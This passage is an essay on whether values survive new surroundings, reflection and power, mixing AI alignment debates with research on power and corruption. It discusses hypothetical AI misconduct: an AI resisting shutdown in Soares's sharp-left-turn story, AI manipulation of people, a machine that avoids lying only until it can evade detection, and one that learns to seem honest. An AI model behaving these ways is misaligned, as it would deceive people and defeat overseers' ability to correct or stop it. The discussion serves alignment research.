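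New surroundings and technology change a person's options. Byrnes points out that ice cream, video games and fentanyl act on innate drives more directly than anything our distant ancestors had. He thinks friendship has mostly been unaffected so far, because puppies and social media are poor substitutes for people, but he worries that virtual friends will be better substitutes. Suppose a lonely man spends every evening with a chatbot companion and gradually stops phoning his brother. He still enjoys company and is still kind to whoever he is talking to. Whether the value he places on friendship has survived depends on how much he ever cared that the other person had a life of their own.

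Altered incentives change what a person gains or loses by acting in a certain way. A scientist who has always reported her results honestly might move to a field where only striking findings lead to jobs. Nobody asks her to invent data, but every experiment allows a dozen defensible analyses, and she begins to prefer whichever gives the most striking answer. Her honesty gives way so gradually that it would be hard to say when it happened. If people learn their values from rewards, incentives that last long enough can also give them new values.

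A persuader chooses what a person sees and hears to change what that person wants or does, and can try another approach if the first fails. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgment, though it is often hard to distinguish from teaching. A cult might recruit a student through her wish to help others. A year later she might still have that wish, but cut off her parents because the cult has used it to convince her that doing so is good for them.

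Reflection means examining one's own values and revising them to remove conflicts. Self-modification goes further and alters the body or brain that produces them. Byrnes gives the examples of people who take Ozempic because they dislike how hungry they are and people who take Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Someone who takes Ozempic for their health is acting on one value to weaken another. They may stop loving large dinners and be happy about the change. So it would be odd to require every value to survive reflection, and anyone who claims that values do survive it has to specify which ones should.

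Gaining power combines several of these changes. A new president has options that no private citizen has, and has less to fear from people who could once have objected. People around the president also have a reason to learn what flatters and persuades him or her. *Human safety problem*, a page on the AI safety wiki Issawiki, quotes a comment that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down in someone who acquires a lot of it. If the comment is right, some of what people take for friendliness is only a way of getting cooperation.

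### Four explanations for one bad contract

People can start to behave badly after a change for quite different reasons. Suppose an official issues building permits in a small town for ten years and never takes a bribe. The government then moves her to a ministry in the capital, where she awards road contracts. Two years later, she helps a company win a contract that should have gone to a rival. There are at least four possible explanations for what she did.

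| What became of her honesty | What happened at the ministry | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Another value replaced it | She came to admire colleagues who put loyalty to the party first. She now finds her old scruples provincial, and the company's owner is a party donor. | Different colleagues |
| She kept it but applied it to the wrong thing | In the town, honesty meant answering every applicant's questions in full. She answered the company's questions in full too, including one about the rival's price. | An explanation of why bids are secret |
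| Something outweighed it | The company offered enough money to pay for her son's operation. She took it and has slept badly ever since. | Another way to pay for the operation |
| She never had it | An auditor visited the town office every month, and she was afraid of him. Nobody audits the ministry. | An auditor |

The leaked price is the clearest failure of generalization, because a disposition that worked in one setting did harm when it carried over to another. Even so, one has to consider the explanation in the last column before blaming her values. If she is horrified to learn what she has done, she lacked a fact. If she doesn't care, then honesty for her always meant being open with the person she was dealing with, not being fair to a rival who wasn't present.

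An official may have turned down several bribes in her first months at the ministry before another value replaced her honesty. Her honesty may have generalized well for as long as it lasted, but it did not persist. If her earlier self would have been appalled by the change, this is value drift.

The bribe is harder to classify. Her honesty may have been as strong in the capital as it was in the town, where the largest bribe anyone offered her was a ham. In that case it generalized, but it was never strong enough to resist an offer this large. Shard theory suggests another possibility. The new office may have been so unlike the old one that it activated her honesty only weakly, which would be a failure of generalization. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether she would have taken the same sum for the same operation in the town.

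If she never valued honesty, her case isn't an example of honesty failing to generalize. Her fear of auditors carried over unchanged to the new post, where there was no auditor to fear. The people who promoted her were wrong to infer from ten clean years under audit that she would be honest without one.

All four are failures of robustness, because in each case she stopped behaving acceptably after the move. A government that only wants good roads may not care which failure occurred, but it should if it plans to send more officials from small towns. An auditor would have stopped the official who was afraid of being caught, but might not have stopped the one who thought she was being helpful.

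### Could people fail as trained systems do?

Issawiki uses "human safety problem" for the human counterpart of a problem in AI safety. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, and a person may likewise face a situation their experience hasn't prepared them for. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the problems of trained systems, which often fail when their surroundings change. These systems also fail on adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as a photograph altered so slightly that people see no difference but the software names the wrong object.

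Dai worries partly about AI systems that sincerely try to help. They might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, or respond to requests for moral advice with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. They might also give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their "moral development can't keep up". People would then get no answer from their values, or one close to random.

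In another discussion, Dai gives an example of the new situations moral development might have to address. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you switch the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, if you never intend to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game, elsewhere in the galaxy, that will run forever? Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because if the creatures don't matter, the computer could be doing something more valuable. Most people have firm views about killing but almost none about saved games, and it isn't obvious how to apply their views about killing to this case.

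The speed of change matters as much as its strangeness. A society that needs ten years of argument to work out how to treat one new kind of creature can cope with a new kind every decade. If a new kind arrives every month, the society will have 119 more to consider by the time it has dealt with the first.

One alignment researcher replied to Dai that the comparison with trained systems is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. Human reasoning has also worked in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image-recognition software can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones it learned from. Dai partly agreed, saying that people can check intuition and explicit reasoning against each other, and that the confusion they feel when the two disagree is a useful warning. But both can be wrong in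 the same direction, or a person can be so confident in one that they override the other. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases in which some people exploited these weaknesses in others.

Nearly everyone in these discussions agrees that some situations make people behave badly, but they disagree about how common such situations are. Dai once thought of human values as something like software with a few rare bugs, but came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly outside it. The migration of billions of people from villages to cities is some evidence that the range is larger than Dai fears, since most of them still loved their children and kept most of their promises. But that migration took generations, and nobody was choosing each migrant's circumstances to make them behave as badly as possible.

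A manipulator chooses how to approach a person. Suppose any one approach has a 0.1 per cent chance of working on that person. Someone who tries only one will almost certainly fail, but someone who can rehearse 5,000 on an accurate simulation of the person has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999^5000), provided the approaches succeed or fail independently. So a value can be extremely reliable in ordinary life and still offer little protection against someone who keeps searching for an approach that works.

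Dai also thinks that it is easier to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. An AI learning to manipulate people can easily measure its success by checking whether the target now believes or does what the AI's owner wants. An AI learning to protect people would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People with simple values can defend themselves by ignoring anything that might change their minds, but people who suspect that they still have something to learn about morality can't do that without giving up the chance to learn it.

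### How reflection settles a conflict

Soares doubts that thinking hard reliably preserves what was good in a mind to begin with, though it may eventually lead a person to a sensible view about saved games. He starts from the fact that many values apply only in certain contexts. For example, people will ruin their shoes to save a drowning child nearby but won't pay as much to save one abroad. Someone who notices this inconsistency can remove it either by caring more about distant children or by deciding that they have been sentimental about the nearby ones.

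Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people each give a nearby child's life a weight of 100 and a distant child's a weight of 1. One settles the conflict by using the higher figure everywhere, and the other by using the lower. They will then differ by a factor of 100 in how much they care about any child. They started with identical values and differed only in how they tended to settle inconsistencies, a habit neither may ever have noticed.

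When feelings conflict, their strength doesn't reliably predict which one will prevail. Soares describes someone who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may give up sneering because of that unease. Most people would call that an improvement, but a faint doubt about kindness could grow in the same way. Soares imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but calculating when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might decide that the game theory is correct, remove its kindness, and find another way to secure cooperation.

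Turner agrees that reflection is sensitive in some respects but expects a strong value to make its holder protect it, much as a caring person refuses the murder pill. In Turner's view, values can lose out when they clash directly with other powerful ones, and the sneering does clash with sympathy and fairness. This argument gives reason to expect the survival of values that already influence most of a person's decisions, including decisions about what to become. It gives much less reason to expect the survival of a value that has no influence while its holder is thinking abstractly, as with kindness in Soares's imagined AI.

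The disagreement is partly about whether anything pulls reflection in a good direction. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that nothing does by default. In his view, many kinds of training teach a mind the same lessons about how to think accurately, because there are facts for it to get right, but no comparable force pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended. Pope replied in a comment on the essay that people's ways of weighing values against each other generalize "really well", better than the values themselves, and may exert an even stronger pull than the one towards accurate thinking.

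Pope reasons that any mind with many context-bound values has to reconcile them. It might propose a general principle, look for cases where following it would badly violate one of those values, and revise the principle when it finds one. Moral philosophers often do this. For example, someone drawn to the rule that doctors should save as many lives as possible revises it after imagining a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to give organs to five others. Pope expects a broad class of learning systems to arrive at something similar, partly because so few people practise this habit that evolution is unlikely to have selected for it specifically. He admits that this part of the argument may seem a stretch.

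Pope's account makes reflection look much less arbitrary than Soares's examples do. A person who checks principles against cases has some protection against following one clever argument to a terrible conclusion. But the method doesn't settle what to do when a principle and a case conflict. Most people who think about the surgeon give up the rule, while a few keep it and decide that their horror is a prejudice. Both groups have removed the inconsistency, and we need a further standard to judge which has improved. The method also finds only the conflicts that a person manages to imagine. If few people reason this way, as Pope says, there have been few chances to see where it leads.

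### The sharp left turn

Soares's essay gave a name to a wider dispute. He expects AI to take a "sharp left turn" when a system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, and he expects the good behaviour its developers saw earlier to break down at that point. In his story, a company trains an AI on video games, where it learns to let certain characters remove it from play, and on moral dilemmas, which it learns to answer correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. The AI then becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the essay, stresses that Soares was proposing a mechanism, not just observing that abilities have so far carried over better than motives.

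Soares's main analogy comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet the humans who descended from them invented condoms. This may be a fair warning to developers that a mind can come to care about something other than what its training selected for. But it is poor evidence that human values generalize badly, because reproductive success was never what people valued. A couple who use a condom may want sex, affection and a small family, just as they would have without one. Pope makes the related point that the useful comparison is between what people value and what activates their reward circuits.

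Byrnes also finds evolution a poor analogy and instead tells a story in which a minor deity called Ev designs humans' innate rewards 100,000 years ago, tests them in the Africa of the time, and returns in 2025. She finds that people still like sweet things and eat when they are hungry, but that they are also deeply interested in the position of Jupiter and in exploring imaginary landscapes from the sofa. Byrnes discusses two writers on AI, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue in effect that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that whether she should be pleased depends on which goal we assign to her, and that she would be surprised in any case.

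The optimists in this dispute, including Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, start by observing that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. They argue that if developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, and the AI can ask when it is unsure.

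Byrnes concludes that the two sides are largely picturing different situations. The optimists picture an AI that meets new tasks with its motives unchanged and has a person on hand to answer its questions. The pessimists picture one that works alone for a long time. Byrnes compares this to a group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep discovering ideas that gave it new options, and it might revise its own aims along the way. In the terms used above, the optimists are mostly thinking of new surroundings, while the pessimists are thinking of new knowledge, new technology and reflection, each repeatedly leading to more of the others.

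In 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI systems could not yet do this to any significant degree. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, so the pessimists' expectations about ability now look more plausible. Their expectations about motives need separate evidence. Mathematicians and software can check a proof, but neither has a similar way to check whether a new goal is good.

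The plague example also shows where the optimists' argument is strong. Almost everyone already objects to plagues, however someone makes them, so the existing preference covers the new method. But the grandmother whose grandchild has XNA has no preference about it yet, and if an AI asked her what she wanted, her answer might depend on how it phrased the question.

### From one change to another

If a value survives one change, that is good evidence that it would survive another that strains it in the same way. The physicists still cared about their friends after learning that solid objects are mostly empty space, which suggests that they would still care after learning whatever replaces quantum mechanics. This is weak evidence about the XNA grandchild, where new knowledge also forces people to decide what they had cared about. It is almost no evidence about a bribe, because the discovery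 gave the physicists nothing to gain by betraying a friend.

The same reasoning applies to the official. Suppose she refuses a very large bribe when she is certain that nobody would find out. Her refusal almost rules out fear of the auditor as the explanation of her record, and she would probably refuse a smaller bribe too. It is much weaker evidence about what she would do if a colleague she respected argued, sincerely and well, that the party donor deserved the contract, because the man offering the bribe never tried to change her mind about what honesty requires.

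Values that survive one change can even be less likely to survive another. An official who never reconsiders anything will be hard to corrupt or manipulate, but may also be slow to accept that a new kind of creature has rights. A more open-minded colleague would probably accept this sooner but be easier for a skilled liar to deceive. Dai notes a similar drawback for people who protect themselves from manipulation by cutting off all contact with others, since they also lose much of what might have improved their values.

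A value that survives several changes one at a time may still fail when they occur together. Suppose the official gives way at five units of pressure, and that a bribe and a good argument that the contract is deserved each exert three. She will resist either one alone but give way when the same visitor brings both. Her record in posts where she never faced both at once would therefore be a doubtful guide to her behavior as minister, when the people with the most to offer her can also hire the best advocates.

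## Kindness among equals and conduct under power

Before making the official a minister, the prime minister might ask the people who know the official best what she is like. Her sister calls her generous, her oldest friends can't remember her ever letting them down, and her former colleagues at the permit office say she always did her share of the dull work. Even if they are all right, the prime minister would still know little about how the official would treat the people of a country.

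Each of these people could have punished her for treating them badly. A friend can stop calling, a sister can tell the rest of the family, and colleagues can leave the dull work on her desk. She also had little to gain by betraying any of them. A patient but selfish person might have behaved in much the same way, like Adam Smith's baker, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. Her friends have probably seen real affection too, but only when affection and self-interest would have led to the same conduct.

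### Four things that change with power

A minister is less likely than a clerk to be punished for wrongdoing, because she may have a say in who investigates her and many of the people who could complain about her need her goodwill. She also has more to gain from it. The largest bribe offered at the permit office was a ham, whereas a corrupt road contract might make her rich or keep her party in office for a decade.

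She also hears less of the truth. Staff whose careers depend on her soon learn which news she dislikes, and they can report a road that has flooded three villages as a success. She might do harm for years out of ignorance, without any change in what she cares about. She is also further from the people her decisions affect. At the permit office she saw an applicant's face when she turned him down, but as a minister she can close forty rural clinics by signing a budget and never meet a patient.

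Family life doesn't test any of this very hard, because her sister tells her when she is being unfair and she eats with most of the people she could hurt at home. The four changes can also affect the same person in different ways. A minister who could not be bribed might still be careless with the lives of people she never sees.

### A threshold for cheating

Suppose a person has an opportunity to cheat. Let g be the gain, q the chance that someone catches them, F the penalty if that happens, and h the inner cost of cheating, which is the guilt or lost pride they would feel even if nobody ever found out. With everything in the same units, the person cheats when

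g > qF + h

We can compare someone who has no scruples about cheating (h = 0) with someone who has some (h = 15), setting the penalty at 100.

| Gain | Chance of getting caught | No scruples (h = 0) | Some scruples (h = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | Honest, since 10 < 20 | Honest, since 10 < 35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | Cheats, since 10 > 1 | Honest, since 10 < 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | Cheats, since 1,000 > 20 | Cheats, since 1,000 > 35 |
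| 1,000 | 0.01 | Cheats, since 1,000 > 1 | Cheats, since 1,000 > 16 |

Friends and colleagues mostly see the conditions in the top row, where the two people behave alike. The two behave differently when the temptation is small and there is hardly any risk. Once the gain reaches 1,000, they behave alike again, and the second person's scruples, though real, make no difference.

Someone who turns down a gain shows that h is at least g − qF. This lower bound is −10 in the top row, which rules out nothing, and 9 in the second. So handing in a wallet found on an empty street can be better evidence of honesty than ten years of fair dealing with friends, but it only shows that h is at least about the value of the wallet. It doesn't show whether h is a few hundred dollars or a few million, and most people never have the chance to gain millions dishonestly.

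Even small temptations are hard to use as evidence of someone's character. Their value as evidence depends on how likely the person thinks they are to get caught, and a witness usually makes that seem more likely. Friends therefore rarely see the most informative choices.

The model treats h as a fixed number, which is too simple. Stealing a million dollars from a hospital would trouble most people more than stealing ten dollars, so h may rise with the gain. If it rises fast enough, large prizes are no more tempting than small ones, and some people may refuse certain acts however large the gain. But power can also lower h. A minister who never meets the patients may feel less guilty about the clinics, and her staff will give her reasons not to feel guilty. If her h falls from 15 to 5, she will cheat for a gain of 10 at a 1 per cent risk (10 > 1 + 5), though she would have refused the same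 offer on the day she took office.

### Hens, dogs and children

A reader raised a related objection in a comment on a post in which Turner and Pope urged alignment researchers to study people. The reader thought it important that people have roughly similar power, noting that we are much less considerate towards animals, which have far less. Someone who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned to settle any conflict by destroying the other side, would probably not care much about anyone.

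Animals are a useful test because they can do little about how we treat them. A hen can't sue the farmer or warn others about him, so its protection depends on his scruples and whatever other people enforce on its behalf. That has given many hens little protection, and many people who would never hurt a dog buy the cheapest eggs.

Other readers replied that some people do care about far weaker beings. Many parents love their small children dearly despite having much more power than them, and many people are devoted to their pets. One of these readers, a vegan who sees animals as morally equal to human children, suspects that parental instincts are involved.

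These examples are not equally strong evidence. Relatives, teachers and courts monitor parents, and natural selection favored caring for one's own children, a pressure that does not extend to how a minister feels about strangers. The vegan is a better example, because no hen can return the kindness and the vegan gives something up at every meal. But the sacrifice is limited to food, and some vegans have friends who admire them for it. Veganism is decent evidence that some people care more about the powerless than about a better dinner, but very little evidence about how they would act if they could gain control of a country.

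One defender of the post thought that the wide variation in kindness between people was a reason for optimism. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people is like halving the group about ten times (2^10 = 1,024), which is weak selection compared with what training can apply to a machine. If weak selection can find people who are much kinder than average, stronger selection may be able to go much further. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that human kindness is already at its limit. But a judge who selects people by their everyday conduct can't distinguish an h of 15 from an h of 1,500, so the ten halvings might do little to improve conduct under power.

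The reader who raised the objection also suggested how concern for the weak could arise among equals. A strong person may fall ill tomorrow, so even the strong have a reason to support a rule that everyone matters equally regardless of power. Once people accept such a rule, it also tends to protect those who were never strong. That reason fades for a ruler too secure to imagine losing power. Such a ruler might still keep the rule out of conviction, but one who supported it only for self-protection would no longer need it.

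### Does honesty need a chance of getting caught?

Byrnes spent a long time going back and forth on whether people's decency depends on some chance of being found out. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist on one of Byrnes's shoulders and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist argues that Approval Reward, the innate reward for other people's good opinion, can produce cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but little else. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, but pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed when tempted to say something untrue. This comes to mind only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so nothing would hold it back. If it also wanted admiration, it could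 brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. In terms of the threshold model, the pessimist suspects that much of what people take for h is really qF, with a tiny q that they feel very strongly.

The optimist answers that pride in one's virtues can guide behaviour without becoming a plan to control anyone's opinion. People also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, the optimist says, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that the hero can compliment them, which the optimist dismisses as very uncommon.

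The pessimist then concedes that pride may work for a while, but suggests that in the long run it needs real approval and a real chance of getting caught, since people tend to go wrong when they are alone for too long or have unchecked power. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had plenty of power for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble", though his government detained opponents without trial. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional contact with reality, developers might find out why and build a machine that doesn't.

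The pessimist doubts it because of a dilemma that Byrnes has not resolved. Suppose a signal teaches a machine which acts are good. If the machine keeps learning from the signal, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the signal no longer matches what its developers meant. If it stops learning from the signal, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they once did. Human rulers face something similar. A president who keeps learning from applause will be taught by flatterers, while one who stops listening has to govern with lessons learned in a life with much less power.

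The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind but, when confident of being right, is hardly bothered by publicly disagreeing with someone who will think less of Byrnes for it. A person who mainly feared disapproval would feel the opposite. Byrnes infers that the real motive is pride in being honest and correct. The difference matters a great deal for machines, because one deterred from lying only by the risk of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan for avoiding detection.

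Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind are "robust to extreme power imbalances", but that they arise only in the right kind of setup and "it's not automatic". The source of the pride matters a lot. Byrnes imagines Bob, who becomes proud of knowing about wine. Bob might learn about wine because the people he admires love it, or he might already love wine, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes says his own honesty developed in the second way, starting from a strong dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things.

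Byrnes tentatively prefers this route for machines too. A machine that seeks a particular person's approval is likely to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across predicts the person's immediate reaction. A love of understanding doesn't depend on anyone's reaction in this way.

The evidence for this is mostly the introspection of one person who has never governed. The lie that nobody would mind is still a good example, because telling it carries almost no penalty, so reluctance to tell it suggests that h is above zero. But people usually gain very little from such lies. Pride in honesty is also only one value, and a ruler who fully has it could still carry out a cruel policy and tell the truth about it.

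### Who falls inside the circle

Even a ruler who took lasting pride in treating others well would need some idea of who the others are. Philosophers use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings whose interests count for a person. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech, soft touch and the like. These detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people and cultures differ on cases in between, such as whether a fly's feelings matter.

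An AI whose circle of moral concern was too small might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, while one whose circle was too large might spend resources that people needed on the welfare of teddy bears.

People's circles can also grow or shrink. Someone who thinks of bees as little automatons may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends have started to care. Since people tend to shut out suffering when that feels better than facing it, a minister who wants to clear a slum has a motive to stop thinking of its residents as neighbours. The distance that comes with power makes this easier, because a minister looking at a line in a budget doesn't see the faces or hear the voices that would set off the innate detectors.

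For an AI, Byrnes leans towards detectors tuned to people, so that it would treat animals well to the extent that people want this. Byrnes thinks people by and large do want it "when it's costless". That is a large exception, because treating hens better usually costs somebody money. This approach would also leave animals dependent on the goodwill of beings far more powerful than they are, which is the position people fear being in themselves.

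### Leaders dividing money

Real rulers are poor evidence that power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more eager to gain power. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this in an experiment with real money, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*.

Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school. The researchers randomly picked 162 as leaders, and each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's share, or take an extra 50 at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, and some could also take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. Whenever a leader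 took extra points, followers lost more than the leader gained.

These are the estimated proportions of leaders who took one of the greedy options:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the greediest option | 39% | 61% |
| With the greediest option | 59% | 78% |

Because the leaders were anonymous, they had almost no chance of being exposed, so their choices mainly reflected how they weighed the gain against their inner discomfort at breaking a norm. The greediest option increased the gain. Having more followers spread the loss over three people instead of one without increasing the gain, because the researchers kept the ratio of the leader's gain to the group's loss fixed. The rise from 39 to 61 per cent therefore suggests that the leaders' discomfort had fallen. Bendahan and colleagues accept that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each follower,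 and compare this to politicians who steal a little from every taxpayer. Their mathematical model assumes that power reduces discomfort at breaking a norm, though they did not measure that discomfort directly.

In the second experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should choose. About 97 per cent rejected the greedy option, and everyone heard the result. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. Each started with one follower. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and made the greediest option available to them in the third. Conditions stayed the same for the other 96.

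Among leaders who had rejected the greedy option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Power clearly made a difference, but more than half of the leaders with little power also broke a standard they had just endorsed.

Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being greedy in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent when they got more followers, and then to 39 per cent when they got the greediest option. The first increase could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.06), but the second is very unlikely to be. So this experiment is better evidence that people abandon their standards for a larger prize than that they abandon them because they command more people.

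### Good character and the feeling of power

Weeks before the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave participants a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer greedy choices at the start, but gaining power made them greedier over time about as much as it did the others, as far as a sample this size could show. Similarly, a reference from the official's old colleagues might accurately describe how honest she is now but give little indication of how much power would change her.

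*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a more hopeful result about moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. This is what we would expect from Byrnes's account of pride.

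The two results may be compatible, because a person can score well on an honesty questionnaire without being proud of being honest. The research on moral identity also concerns the feeling of power, which people can have without controlling anyone's money. Bendahan and colleagues warn that many experiments on power only ask people to imagine or remember having it, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect. If participants guess that they are expected to behave well, those who are proud of being moral have a particular reason to do so.

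Another possibility is that power changes how people see themselves. In the second Swiss experiment, power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, and Mead et al. (2018) followed this up. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told all of them that they had the best leadership score. They then told half that they would be the boss of a group task and control its rewards, and the rest that they would share control equally. The researchers expected power to make people feel more entitled, especially those with high testosterone, and concluded that inflated narcissism helps explain why power corrupts. They assigned power at random but only measured narcissism, so the link from narcissism to misconduct is less certain than the link from power to narcissism.

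*Does power corrupt the mind?* comes closest to repeating the Swiss design. It again varied the number of followers and the number of ways to divide the money, this time with 445 business students at a European university, according to a summary by the business school CEIBS. Leaders with more options again behaved more selfishly. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, but the evidence that this made them more selfish was only suggestive. The effect of having more options therefore looks fairly dependable, while the effect of having more followers is still uncertain.

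### What happens across many experiments

Reviews of the wider research don't show that power simply makes people worse. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, note that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but also gives people more freedom to express themselves, so its consequences are not always bad. A much larger review of more than 400 studies, which the W. P. Carey School of Business describes in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), found that power affects behaviour mostly by changing how people feel, and that it amplifies traits they already have. If so, a person's kindness is useful evidence about how they would govern, provided that it is one of their traits and doesn't come partly from fear of their neighbours.

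Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, combined 132 samples and found that unethical behaviour was more common among people with more power but less common among people with more status, meaning the respect of others. This would make sense if people with status behave well to keep that respect and powerful people can manage without it. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked at kind acts that bring the helper no extra status and found that power increased them more than status did, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

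*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is the review most relevant to the question of getting caught. It combined 106 results from 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel temporarily more or less powerful, and found no significant overall effect on kind or cooperative behaviour. But power increased kind behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did, and reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could, although the margin of error for the reduction just reached zero.

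These results are some evidence that power makes people kinder when others are watching, and rather weak evidence that it makes them more selfish when nobody is. At face value they match what the pessimist on Byrnes's shoulder would predict, but the figures for private behaviour may contain errors. Zhu and colleagues list thirteen of these, and five are negative numbers with margins of error centred on positive numbers. If the margins are right and the minus signs are wrong, a plain average of the thirteen rises from about −0.4 to slightly above zero, and the selfishness in private disappears. The public result doesn't have this problem, but it rests on only ten figures, and two of the experiments seem to appear twice.

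### From three dollars to a country

The sums in these experiments were small. In the first Swiss experiment, the highest-paid leader earned about $9 more than the lowest-paid. In the second, 100 points were worth $2, so the greedy option paid a leader an extra $1 a round and the greediest option an extra $3. These sums are reasonable for a student's time, but they are far smaller than what a minister could steal, let alone what someone could gain by controlling a country.

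The experiments also reproduce only some of the changes that come with power. Bendahan and colleagues varied how much a leader could gain and how many people shared the loss, and kept the chance of exposure close to zero. But the leaders knew exactly how much each choice would cost their followers, so the experiments can't show what happens when everyone around a leader hides bad news. The leaders also couldn't rewrite the rules or punish a critic, and their power ended with the session.

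Larger stakes do not necessarily make people behave worse, because guilt can grow with the harm. A student who takes an extra $3 in a game costs three classmates $1.20 each, and all of them still go home with some money. Many people who would do that would be horrified to ruin three families. The students who refused are just as hard to judge. Someone who turns down $3 five times in a row, with almost no risk of exposure, has shown that their scruples are worth at least about $3 each time. They may be worth far more, but the experiment did not raise the offer any further.

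## When shared values are pursued to extremes

Suppose the official ends up running the country. She is incorruptible, her staff tell her the truth, and she sincerely wants the best for everyone. People who voted for her because they agreed with her about clinics and roads might still hate what she would do if she could arrange the whole world as she liked, because two people can agree on every choice they have ever faced and still disagree about choices far outside that range.

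Extreme optimization means considering a far wider range of options than people ordinarily face and choosing the best one according to some set of values. Value fragility is the claim that if one agent shapes the future this way, the result will be close to worthless by the standards of anyone whose values differ even slightly from that agent's.

### Minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), an early statement of the idea, Yudkowsky imagines minds that share almost all our values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might settle for the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover, without having done either. A third might fill the galaxies with busy, successful creatures that aren't conscious, so nobody would enjoy any of it.

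These examples make a good case that leaving out a whole value can ruin a future, but we learn less from them about a value that is present but slightly off. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes Katja Grace's reply that human faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to produce faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

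Yudkowsky has made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. At his most pessimistic, he expects that small random changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value. But *In Praise of Boredom* identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most damage, and adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only those three. Nearly everyone has all three. If they matter that much more than the rest, two people could differ in many other ways without either finding the other's ideal future worthless.

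### Why agreement may not last

The usual argument for fragility starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded, distinguishes several ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some irrelevant variation, so selecting for a high measure also selects for the irrelevant part. Height helps in basketball, but MIRI notes that the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random seven-footer would probably have been worse. Selection still helps. If the goal and the irrelevant part are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, something that scores 10 points above average on the measure can be expected to be 5 points above average on the goal, and something that scores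 20 above can be expected to be 10 above.

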